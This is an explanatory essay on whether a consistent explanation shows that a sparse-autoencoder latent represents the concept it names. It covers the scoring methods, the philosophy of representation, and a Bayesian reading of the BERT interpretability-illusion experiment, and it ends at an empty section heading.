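# Does a consistent explanation show that a latent represents the concept it names?

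## How latents are found, explained and checked

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to break the model's internal activity into many separate signals, called latents. The full set of latents that one SAE has learned is its dictionary, which usually contains tens of thousands of latents or more. Latents don't come with names, so researchers read texts on which a latent is active, or have a language model read them, and write down what the texts have in common, such as "terms from mathematics" or "misspelt words". Other people then rely on these descriptions when they look up a latent in a public catalogue or audit a model for safety. It therefore matters how much confidence a description deserves when the only evidence for it is that it fits the texts its author read.

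### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so we can describe directions in that space. A single neuron is one number in the list and corresponds to one direction, as does a fixed mixture of several neurons.

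Single neurons are a poor place to look for meaning because many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and French text pushes the activations in the direction (1, 0), prices in the direction (0, 1), and chess in the direction (1, 1). Someone who watches only the first neuron will see it respond to French and chess and will find no sensible label for it. The three directions are still easy to tell apart, provided that French text and prices seldom appear together.

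### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is an attempt to recover such directions without knowing in advance what they are. In the notation of *Gemma Scope 2* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), the paper behind Google DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, it takes the activations x of one token and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

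The first equation is the encoder, which produces one number per latent, the latent's activation on that token. Each row of $W_{enc}$ measures how far x points in one direction, $b_{enc}$ shifts the result up or down, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. If only latents 7 and 40 are active on a token, with values 3 and 1, the reconstruction is three times direction 7 plus direction 40 plus the constant $b_{dec}$.

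Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S on the latents' activity, weighted by λ. In early SAEs, σ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S was the sum of the activations. McDougall and colleagues instead use the number of active latents as S, and their σ (JumpReLU) zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each latent. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty, keep only the k largest activations on each token and train on reconstruction error alone. They built a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 this way. The Gemma 3 dictionaries are smaller, with about 16,000 to about a million latents and targets of 10 to 150 active latents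 per token.

The training loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. The hope is that a dictionary trained to rebuild every activation from a few latents will learn meaningful ones, and often they do look meaningful. But Gao and colleagues point out that, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no interesting structure.

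Many papers call the units of an SAE "features", which is also the word for the concepts that the model itself supposedly uses. McDougall and colleagues call the units "latents" to distinguish them from those concepts.

### From activating examples to an explanation

Latent 5,210 is an invented example from a dictionary of 16,384 latents. At the end of training, it is a row of the encoder and a column of the decoder, and nobody knows what it responds to. The usual way to find out has three steps, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

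First they run the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. Even this much text gives few examples for many latents, because most are active on under 0.1 percent of it. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 30 percent of the latents in a layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15 percent were never active.

Next, researchers collect activating examples, pieces of text on which the latent is active. For latent 5,210, these might include "Officials postponed the match until Friday", "the airline delayed our flight" and "they pushed back the launch". Many researchers use only the top-activating examples, those on which the latent is most active. Paulo and colleagues prefer a wider sample because the choice of examples affects what the explanation covers.

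The third step is to write an explanation. A person can do this, but with thousands of latents the explainer is normally a language model. Paulo and colleagues show theirs 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a concise description of the common pattern. They also tell the explainer that it need not mention uninformative examples. For latent 5,210, it might answer "verbs for moving an event to a later time".

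That is now a consistent explanation. It fits the examples the explainer used to write it, but nobody has checked it against any other text yet.

### Three ways to score an explanation

To score an explanation, a language model called the scorer uses it to predict where the latent is active in a set of texts, without seeing the latent's activations. More accurate predictions give the explanation a higher automated score. Paulo and colleagues use 100 texts on which the latent is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it is inactive. Three scores are in common use.

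**Simulation** asks for a number on every token. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the latent responds to each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}$ and the true ones a. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out as OpenAI's original code computes it, over all tokens t of all texts s pooled together:

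$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

Bars denote averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the latent's activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose latent 5,210 has the activations 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 on the six words of "Officials postponed the match until Friday". A scorer using the explanation above might predict 0, 9, 0, 0, 3, 0, which gives a correlation of 0.94. With the explanation "words about sport", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, which gives a correlation of −0.2. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them does not change the score, so simulation measures whether the scorer gets the pattern of activations right, not their scale.

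**Detection** is coarser. The scorer sees a whole text with nothing marked and answers yes or no: does this text activate the latent? Chen defines the score as balanced accuracy,

$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active texts with a yes} + \text{share of inactive texts with a no}\big).$$

A scorer that correctly labels 90 of 100 active texts and 70 of 100 inactive ones gets 0.80, the average of the two rates. Guessing gets 0.5. Averaging prevents a scorer from doing well by always giving the same answer. If only one text in a thousand activates a latent, a scorer that labels every text inactive is right 99.9 percent of the time, but its average is still 0.5 because it can't tell active texts from inactive ones.

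**Fuzzing** applies the same yes-or-no question to tokens. The scorer sees each text with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. If "postponed" is marked in the sentence about the match, the right answer is yes. In activating texts, the marks are on tokens where the latent is active. In the other texts, the software samples which tokens to mark. The score is again balanced accuracy.

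Papers define these scores slightly differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scores detection and fuzzing by the area under the ROC curve. For detection, this is the chance that the scorer ranks a random active text above a random inactive one. SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks for SAEs, reports the share of correct predictions, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A detection score of 0.8 in one paper may therefore not mean the same as 0.8 in another.

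One explanation can also do well on one score and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose explanation is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information ...". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. In fuzzing, the scorer could match a marked "is" to the explanation, but in detection the explanation was too vague about context for it to predict whether the latent would respond to an unmarked sentence. For their main dictionary, the median scores were about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations.

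All three scores agree moderately with human judgement, which gives them some support. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations matched particular texts, and the scores' rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, the scores also depend on things other than the explanation, such as how the software builds the test items.

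### Where the procedure comes from and who uses it

The loop of explaining and then scoring is older than its use on SAEs. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced it for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 wrote the explanations and scored them by simulation. They ran it on all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. In OpenAI's short summary, published under the same title, the team reports that just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. They also give a warning that still applies: even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

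Researchers soon applied the loop to latents as well as neurons, but cost became the obstacle. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulation for 100,000 latents costs $3,600 in its cheaper form with the open model Llama 70B as scorer, while fuzzing costs $676 and detection $588. They devised fuzzing and detection to reduce the cost, and because they wanted explanations to distinguish texts that activate a latent from texts that don't. EleutherAI, the research group behind the software, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

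In 2026 this is still the standard procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues write that it underlies most evaluations of how interpretable SAEs are. EleutherAI maintains the software, called delphi, and Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up a latent's examples, explanation and scores, runs on related code. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows Neuronpedia's version, with 50 activating and 50 random texts of 32 tokens for each latent. Simulation is also still used. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a latent may contribute to the detector's verdict only if its explanation reaches a set simulation score, and the explanations then serve as the reasons for the verdict.

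Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, although the same post announces a new suite of them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call SAEs the most widely adopted framework for breaking the internals of language models into interpretable units in *DECODE*.

### Four things that people call consistency

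When someone says that the explanation of latent 5,210 is consistent, or that it "holds up", they may mean any of four things.

1. The explanation fits the examples from which the explainer wrote it.
2. It predicts new examples from the same body of text.
3. It still predicts the latent on other data, for instance on computer code or Wikipedia when the examples came from general web text.
4. Independent attempts agree: other explainers write much the same description, or a second SAE, trained afresh, yields a latent that calls for it.

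A consistent explanation is one that fits the original examples. The other three kinds of evidence could also support it, but a researcher has to gather each of them separately.

Some published scores measure only how well a description fits the examples it was based on. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o receives a latent's top-activating examples and returns both a description and an interpretability score. The researchers compared GPT-4o's annotations with human ones, which checks the judge but not whether a description predicts text the judge never saw. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter design that tests prediction. It takes the examples for explaining and testing from separate articles, and two language models from different developers test each other's descriptions. It also deliberately includes hard inactive texts, on which another latent with a similar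 direction is active.

Scores that are stable under one change to the procedure may not be stable under another. Van der Ben and colleagues varied one part of the procedure at a time and measured how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between latents, on a scale where 1 means all of it. For detection on the small model Pythia-160M, the figure was 0.75 when they changed the explainer and 0.15 when they changed the body of text. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since a latent can be specific to one kind of writing, but the instability persisted even between two collections of general web text. The wording of the explanations stayed similar across conditions, while their scores changed considerably. Lacking ground truth, Kim and colleagues use agreement among explainers as a proxy for reliability, but they concede that explainers may agree because they share the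 same biases.

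## What it means to say that a latent represents a concept

Explanations have no ground truth to check against, partly because people mean different things by "latent L represents concept C". Yetman (2025) complains in *Representation in large language models* that machine learning researchers apply the word "representation" to nearly anything that lies causally between a network's input and its output. In this loosest sense, every latent represents something, so the claim can't be wrong and is uninformative.

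Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" to work out what someone claims by giving a neuron such a label. The example works equally well for a latent. Suppose an explainer gave latent L this label after reading ten snippets on which L is active: "she founded the company in 2001", "the 2003 invasion of Iraq", "he left Leeds in 2002", "the 2000 election", "the bridge opened in 2000", "the band split up in 2001", "they won the cup in 2002", "the mine closed in 2003", "the family moved to Lyon in 2001" and "the museum reopened in 2002".

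### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who says that L represents these years may be claiming any of the following:

1. L is active on some texts that mention these years.
2. L carries information about whether a text mentions them.
3. L is active on all texts that mention them and on no others.
4. The model's later computation uses L as a sign of these years.
5. Training gave L that role.

The claims get roughly stronger down the list, but a later claim does not always require the earlier ones. Claim 4, for example, does not require claim 3, because a model could use L as a sign of these years even if L sometimes missed one.

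One snippet is enough to establish claim 1, and the explainer has ten. Claim 1 is the only claim on the list that a consistent explanation establishes by itself. It is also very weak, since a latent that was active on every text would satisfy it.

Claim 2 needs a definition of information. Yetman uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

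$$I(C;L) = H(C) - H(C \mid L).$$

Here H(C) is the entropy of C, the uncertainty in bits about whether a text mentions one of the years, and H(C | L) is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether L is active. Suppose 100 of 200 texts mention one of the years, so that H(C) is 1 bit. If L is active on 80 of those texts and on 20 of the others, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so L carries 0.28 bits of information about C. If L is active on all 200 texts, it carries no information about C. The calculation requires texts on which L is inactive, but the standard procedure gives the explainer only activating examples.

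Carrying information is also common. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. L presumably carries information about many things besides years, such as whether a text is a news report and whether its verbs are in the past tense.

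Claim 3 is the one that Huang and colleagues make precise. They treat the meaning of an explanation E as the set of strings it picks out, written ⟦E⟧, and read E as the claim that, for every input q in a test set,

$$a(q) > 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q \in ⟦E⟧,$$

where a(q) is the neuron's activation on q. The set contains "2001" but also "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other phrases, so a tester has to make do with a finite part of it, plus some strings from outside it, such as "pizza" and "$5.75". Writing the set down also exposes vagueness in the label. Does "between 2000 and 2003" include 2000 and 2003? Huang and colleagues decide that it does, and they remark that explanations "often need their own explanations".

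The ten snippets give some support to the "no others" half of claim 3, because every text on which L was active turned out to mention one of the years. They give no support to the "all" half, because nobody went looking for texts that mention 2002 and leave L inactive. Scoring the explanation may not help either. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001", so that half of the explanation is wrong. The original OpenAI procedure scored an explanation on ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. Only a random text containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If a share p of all texts contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is

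$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

With p at 0.1 percent, the mistake escapes notice about 199 times in 200, and the explanation can get a perfect score.

Claims 1 to 3 concern when L is active and leave open whether the model uses it. Harding (2023) addresses use in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which draws on the philosophy of cognitive science. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Use here means that the model would do worse at the task if someone reduced the information about the property, in whatever form the later layers read it, and left the activations otherwise unchanged.

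Yetman adds that the information has to affect the model's output in a way that fits its content. Someone who uses the map of Toronto to soak up spilt milk is using the map, but not as a map. Similarly, when a researcher switches L off, predictions that depend on the date should get worse, while predictions about, say, French spelling should stay the same. We return later to whether researchers can establish this by intervening on the model. The ten snippets provide no evidence about it because they record only what makes L active.

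Claim 5 adds a condition about history. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, processes such as natural selection and learning explain why there are systems whose internal states serve a function. In a language model the obvious such process is training, but the SAE is trained separately from the model. The SAE's training produced L because L helps to rebuild activations, while the model's training produced the later layers that read those activations. Claim 5 must therefore mean that the model's training shaped the later layers to use L's direction as a sign of these years, because doing so improved the model's predictions. Evidence for this would have to come from the course of training, for instance from saved earlier versions of the model. Harding notes that models go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it may be unclear which stage counts. Yetman's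 conditions for representation do not mention history, so someone who accepts them can stop at claim 4.

### Why ten snippets do not fix the concept

Suppose we set use and training aside and ask only for the right description of when L is active. The label fits all ten snippets, but so do the three descriptions below. Each differs from the label on some text the explainer never saw.

| Rival description | A text on which L should be active if the rival is right, but not if the label is |
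|---|---|
| Numbers between 2000 and 2003, whatever they count | "The hall seats 2002 people" |
| The year in which a past event took place | "The bridge opened in 1987" |
| Years between 2000 and 2003 in English texts, and chess openings in all other languages | A German article about the Sicilian Defence |

More snippets would rule out some rivals but always leave others. Suppose only 100 other texts existed. L could be active or inactive on each, so there would be 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible patterns of activity, all consistent with the ten snippets. Checking one more text would halve that number.

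The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for inductive reasoning in general. Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and all were green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and observed before now, or blue and not observed before now. The thousand emeralds are all grue too, so they fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis predicts that the next emerald will be blue. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, an introduction to the puzzle, concludes that instances do not confirm every generalisation they fit.

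The description with the chess openings is grue-like, because it matches the label on the texts the explainer saw but differs from it on others. Many single neurons respond to mixtures just as odd, so sounding contrived is not enough reason to reject such a description of a latent.

Goodman's puzzle concerns texts that nobody has checked, but a different problem would remain even if we had checked every text. Suppose that L is active on every mention of the four years and also on "the hall seats 2002 people". We could say that L represents years and that its activation on the hall sentence is an error. We could also say that L represents years or seat counts, in which case the activation is correct. A complete record of L's activations fits both accounts.

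Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Its best-known version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is in Jerry Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style". Fodor was criticizing the idea that a mental symbol means whatever causes it. If both dogs and blows to the head cause the symbol X, why does X mean "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head"? The second meaning is a disjunction, which gives the problem its name. *Covariance II*, a book chapter on Fodor's theory, describes a crude version in which a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it, and finds two difficulties: some things that aren't cats cause the symbol for cats, and not all cats cause it. Anyone who infers a latent's meaning from the examples that activate it faces the same two difficulties.

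Fodor's own answer was that some causes depend on others, a relation he called asymmetric dependence. A horse seen on a dark night may cause the symbol for cows, but only because cows cause that symbol, and cows would still cause it if horses did not. On this view, L represents years if its response to the hall depends on its response to years and not the other way round. That may be true of L, but no collection of activating examples could show it, because it is a claim about what would happen if L did not respond to years.

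### Concepts that pick out the same texts

Two concepts are coextensive if they apply to exactly the same things. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" and "years written as 200 followed by a digit below 4" cover the same four years, though the first concept is about time and the second is about numerals. Even the phrase "the year before 2002" does not separate them, since it refers to 2001, which satisfies both. Any text falls under both concepts or neither, so no example, activating or inactive, can favour one over the other.

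If two properties only tend to occur together, someone can test L on a text that has one without the other, which is impossible with coextensive concepts. For example, mentions of these years often occur in news reports, but someone can write a recipe that mentions 2001 and see whether L is active on it.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by identifying the meaning of an explanation with a set of strings, so the two descriptions of L mean the same thing. This definition is convenient for testing, but it ignores a distinction that may matter for what the model does. L has to do with dates if the later layers use it to decide who was president at the time, but with numerals if they use it to predict the next digit after "200". In the second case, a researcher who relied on the label and switched off L to remove the model's sense of date would not get the result they expected.

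Differences in use can distinguish these two concepts, but they may not distinguish every pair. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog post, Frances Egan argues that the natural relations that connect a mental state to cows connect it equally to "cow stages", meaning cows at a moment in time. She concludes that no existing theory based on information or biological function picks out contents as fine-grained as people assume. This worry seems to me much less pressing for labels on latents, because a difference that doesn't show up in any text or in anything the model does is unlikely to mislead an auditor.

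### Choosing the better explanation

The obvious reply to Goodman-style rivals is that scientists never choose hypotheses by fit alone. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They have in mind a real case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both looked valid but described contradictory mechanisms.

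Some of their virtues concern data. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, and fruitfulness is the same for data that were not available when someone came up with the explanation. Simplicity can mean the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that an explanation be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

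$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where k(E) measures complexity. In other words, no small edit to the explanation should improve its balance of fit and simplicity.

This handles the chess openings well, because adding them makes the description longer without changing its fit to the ten snippets, so the score falls. It also handles "the year in which a past event took place", but because that label fits the snippets less well. Suppose that L responded to every year from 1900 to 2025 and that texts mentioned all 126 years equally often. The chance that ten random activating snippets would all fall between 2000 and 2003 is (4/126)<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>−15</sup>. Leaving the range out of the label would therefore worsen the fit by about 50 bits, and would probably shorten the description by less than that. This argument assumes that the activating examples are a random sample.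 If the explainer was given only the top ones, L might also be active on other years, but less strongly.

Ten examples that are all years only slightly favor the label "years" over "numbers between 2000 and 2003". If 95 percent of such numbers in ordinary text are years, ten random ones will all be years with a probability of 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6. The label "years" makes that outcome certain, so its advantage is less than one bit, and the two descriptions are about equally long. To decide between them, a researcher has to show the model a sentence about a hall with 2002 seats and check whether the latent activates. This is a test of fruitfulness, which a consistent explanation doesn't provide.

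Goodman saw that simplicity depends on which words a language treats as basic. "Grue" seems complicated because its definition mentions time. But suppose a language had "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, where something is bleen if it is blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and bleen otherwise", and they would find green the complicated colour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of description length likewise depends on a background theory. For an explainer the background is English, and a category that takes a paragraph to describe in English may be simple for the model. Where two concepts are coextensive, choosing the simpler one means choosing "years between 2000 and 2003" over the clumsy phrase about digits, even if the model uses L for digits.

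I think simplicity is a good reason to test the label before testing the chess openings, but a much weaker reason to believe the label without testing it.

### Letting the model's use decide

Accounts that tie representation to use can avoid the disjunction problem because they allow for error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts information, which is always true, with representation, which may be false. According to Harding, a representation inside a network is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks, which usually makes the output worse.

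So we can ask what the model does after "the hall seats 2002 people". If L's activity there makes the model continue as though it had just read a date, L seems to represent years and to have activated here by mistake. If the model treats 2002 as a quantity, and L contributes to that, "numbers between 2000 and 2003" is the better description. The two descriptions fit the ten snippets equally well but lead to different predictions about the model's output.

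But the problem recurs in another form. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider a network that is given two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. An algorithm for this task has an intermediate variable that stands for, say, "these two faces have the same expression". Suppose a network follows this algorithm except on one pair of faces with different expressions, which it processes as a match, giving the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it misrepresents this pair. Yet another algorithm, whose variable stands for "same expression, or this particular pair", describes the network's causal structure perfectly. Under that description, the network has made no error of representation.

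Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if we may prefer a causal description that fits less well than another. They suggest two grounds for doing so. The larger system may tend to correct the wrong answer, or the simpler algorithm may be more useful for prediction. The second ground again appeals to explanatory virtues. Looking at how L is used gives us much more data for choosing a description of it, but we still have to make that choice.

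Yetman disagrees with Harding that the possibility of error should be one of the criteria. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly still works for a driver who stays on the highways, so misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain a person's ability to get between any two points in the city. For L, this means evidence from a single prompt template, such as "The year after 2001 is", would support only a narrow claim. A person who says without qualification that L represents these years is also making a prediction about L in stories, timetables and legal documents.

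### Meanings that do not fit in a sentence

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) doubt that there has to be a sentence that describes a latent. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning and so tell activating examples from others, even if they can't state that meaning briefly.

Their test uses no explanations. A judge sees five snippets and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the snippets activate the latent, while the intruder activates only other latents. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, human judges (the two authors) averaged 65 percent, and a third of the latents had scores above 80 percent. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of a language model doing the same task. People can evidently recognise what many latents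 respond to without first writing it down.

A one-sentence explanation can also leave out differences in how strongly a latent activates. Paulo and Belrose ran a version of the test in which all five snippets activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If latents were simple on-off signals for one concept each, the judge should do no better than chance. With four snippets from the strongest tenth and an intruder from the weakest, a language model picked the intruder 51 percent of the time. They infer that most latents are not both binary and limited to one meaning. L might be strongly active on 2001, moderately on 2003 and faintly on 1999, but the label "years between 2000 and 2003" would not distinguish 2001 from 2003 and would exclude 1999.

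However, the intruder test does little to show which description of L is right. Given four of the ten snippets and "the soup needs more salt", anyone will choose the soup, whether L responds to years, numbers or past events. Only an intruder such as "the hall seats 2002 people" would distinguish the label from the number description, and random sampling will seldom produce one. A high score shows that the activating examples have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't support one name for it over another, as the claim that L represents *these years* requires.

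### When a useful description is enough

A more relaxed view is that a label has to be useful but doesn't have to be true in any deep sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this usefulness pragmatic utility and treat it as a kind of fruitfulness. Researchers have tested whether SAE latents are useful by using them to remove knowledge from a model or to build classifiers. These tests can succeed even when nobody has settled what the latents represent.

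Which of these claims must be true of L depends on how it is used. An archivist who wants to find articles about the early 2000s can use L as a filter, and it hardly matters whether L responds to years or to numbers, because nearly all the numbers in that range are years. An occasional false match, such as a concert hall, takes only a few seconds to discard. An engineer who wants the model to stop drawing on events from those years needs claim 4 to be true. If L only helps the model predict digits, switching it off will not remove the model's knowledge of the 2003 invasion. An auditor who finds L inactive on a document and concludes that the document does not mention these years is relying on the "all" half of claim 3, for which the ten snippets provide no evidence.

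## What a shared pattern among the top examples is worth as evidence

Ten snippets with a common theme still look like evidence for something. If the ten texts on which a latent is most active all mention the same thing, coincidence seems a poor explanation. For latent 5,210, which had the explanation "verbs for moving an event to a later time", the reasoning goes like this:

1. The top-activating examples share the concept C, the postponing of an event.
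2. They would be unlikely to share C if the latent did not represent C.
3. Therefore the latent probably represents C.

Anyone can check the first premise by reading the examples. The second is harder to check, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Let R be the claim that the latent represents C, and S the observation that its top examples share C. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(\text{not }R\mid S)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(S\mid \text{not }R)}.$$

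The odds on R after seeing the examples equal the odds beforehand times the last fraction, called the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is close to 1 because a latent that represents postponement will almost certainly have top examples about postponement. The ratio is therefore roughly 1 divided by P(S | not R), and the second premise is in effect that this probability is small. The table shows the results for even starting odds.

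| Chance that the examples share C if the latent does not represent C | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it represents C, given the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 56% |

A latent's top ten examples might all mention a postponement even if the latent does not represent postponement. It might respond to a rival concept that fits the same ten texts, or to news about sport and airlines, where postponements are common. The chance of this can therefore be higher than the chance that ten random texts would all mention a postponement, which is 10<sup>−30</sup> if one text in a thousand does.

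The explainer chose the concept after reading the examples. If they had all been recipes, "recipes" would have looked just as convincing as an explanation. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often an explainer finds some description that fits the top examples of a unit that does not represent the concept described. Researchers can estimate this by showing people the top examples of directions that there is no reason to think are meaningful.

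### The experiment on BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for single neurons, before anyone applied SAEs to language models at scale. BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. They used the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes for a special token at the start of each sentence, so each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

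They computed these points for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a randomly chosen neuron, they took the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most. For comparison, they took the ten sentences that lay furthest along a random direction in the same space, and sets of ten sentences drawn at random.

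Two annotators read each set and recorded any pattern they saw. A pattern could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 | 3 |
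| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 | 14 |

Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.98, and dividing it by the third gives 5.8.

The ratio of 5.8 between sorted and unsorted sentences shows that sorting by a neuron's activation groups similar sentences, so the activations are not noise. The patterns in the sorted sets were also stronger, covering 6.8 of the ten sentences on average, compared with about 5 in the randomly chosen sets that had a pattern. But sorting along random directions did just as well on both measures, with a ratio of 5.9 and patterns covering 6.9 sentences. Sorting along almost any direction in this space seems to produce a pattern.

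The likelihood ratio of 0.98 compares neurons with random directions. Because it is so close to 1, finding a pattern gives no reason to think that one is looking at a neuron rather than a random direction. Even if every neuron showed a pattern, finding one would be weak evidence, because random directions show a pattern 82 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 1/0.82, or 1.22, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 55 percent.

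A fair number of BERT's neurons could still have a clear meaning, because with such a low ceiling they would not raise the overall rate by much. A random direction is also an imperfect stand-in for a meaningless one, because it may partly overlap with directions that the model uses. Both ratios measure only whether annotators found any pattern, not whether a particular description was right, and the two annotators did not have to find the same pattern.

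### How far to trust the ratios

The samples are small. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the BERT paper has no confidence intervals. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of 0.76 to 1.26 for the first ratio and 2.3 to 15 for the second. The experiment therefore rules out that people see patterns much more often in neurons than in random directions, but they could still see them modestly more often.

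The mix of corpora also differed between conditions. Quora supplied 5 of the 25 neuron sets, for example, and 10 of the 33 sets for random directions. This matters little, since the ratios are 0.98 and 6.2 when each corpus gets equal weight. Each corpus has too few sets to use on its own. On the novels, annotators agreed on a pattern in 3 of 6 neuron sets and 2 of 6 sets for random directions.

Adjusting for the number of readers matters more. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted a pattern only if both annotators found one, whereas latents are usually interpreted by a single explainer. Picking one of the two annotators at random would have given a pattern in 84 percent of neuron sets and 33 percent of random sets, each made up of ten unrelated sentences. The ratio between the two rates therefore falls from 5.8 to about 2.6.

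These numbers do not apply directly to SAEs. A latent is inactive on most texts, while these neurons have some value on every sentence. SAE training also selects directions that can reconstruct activations with only a few latents active at a time. Both differences could make top examples more informative. The ratio has to be measured again for latents, which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) and other work discussed later try to do.

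### One neuron with three meanings

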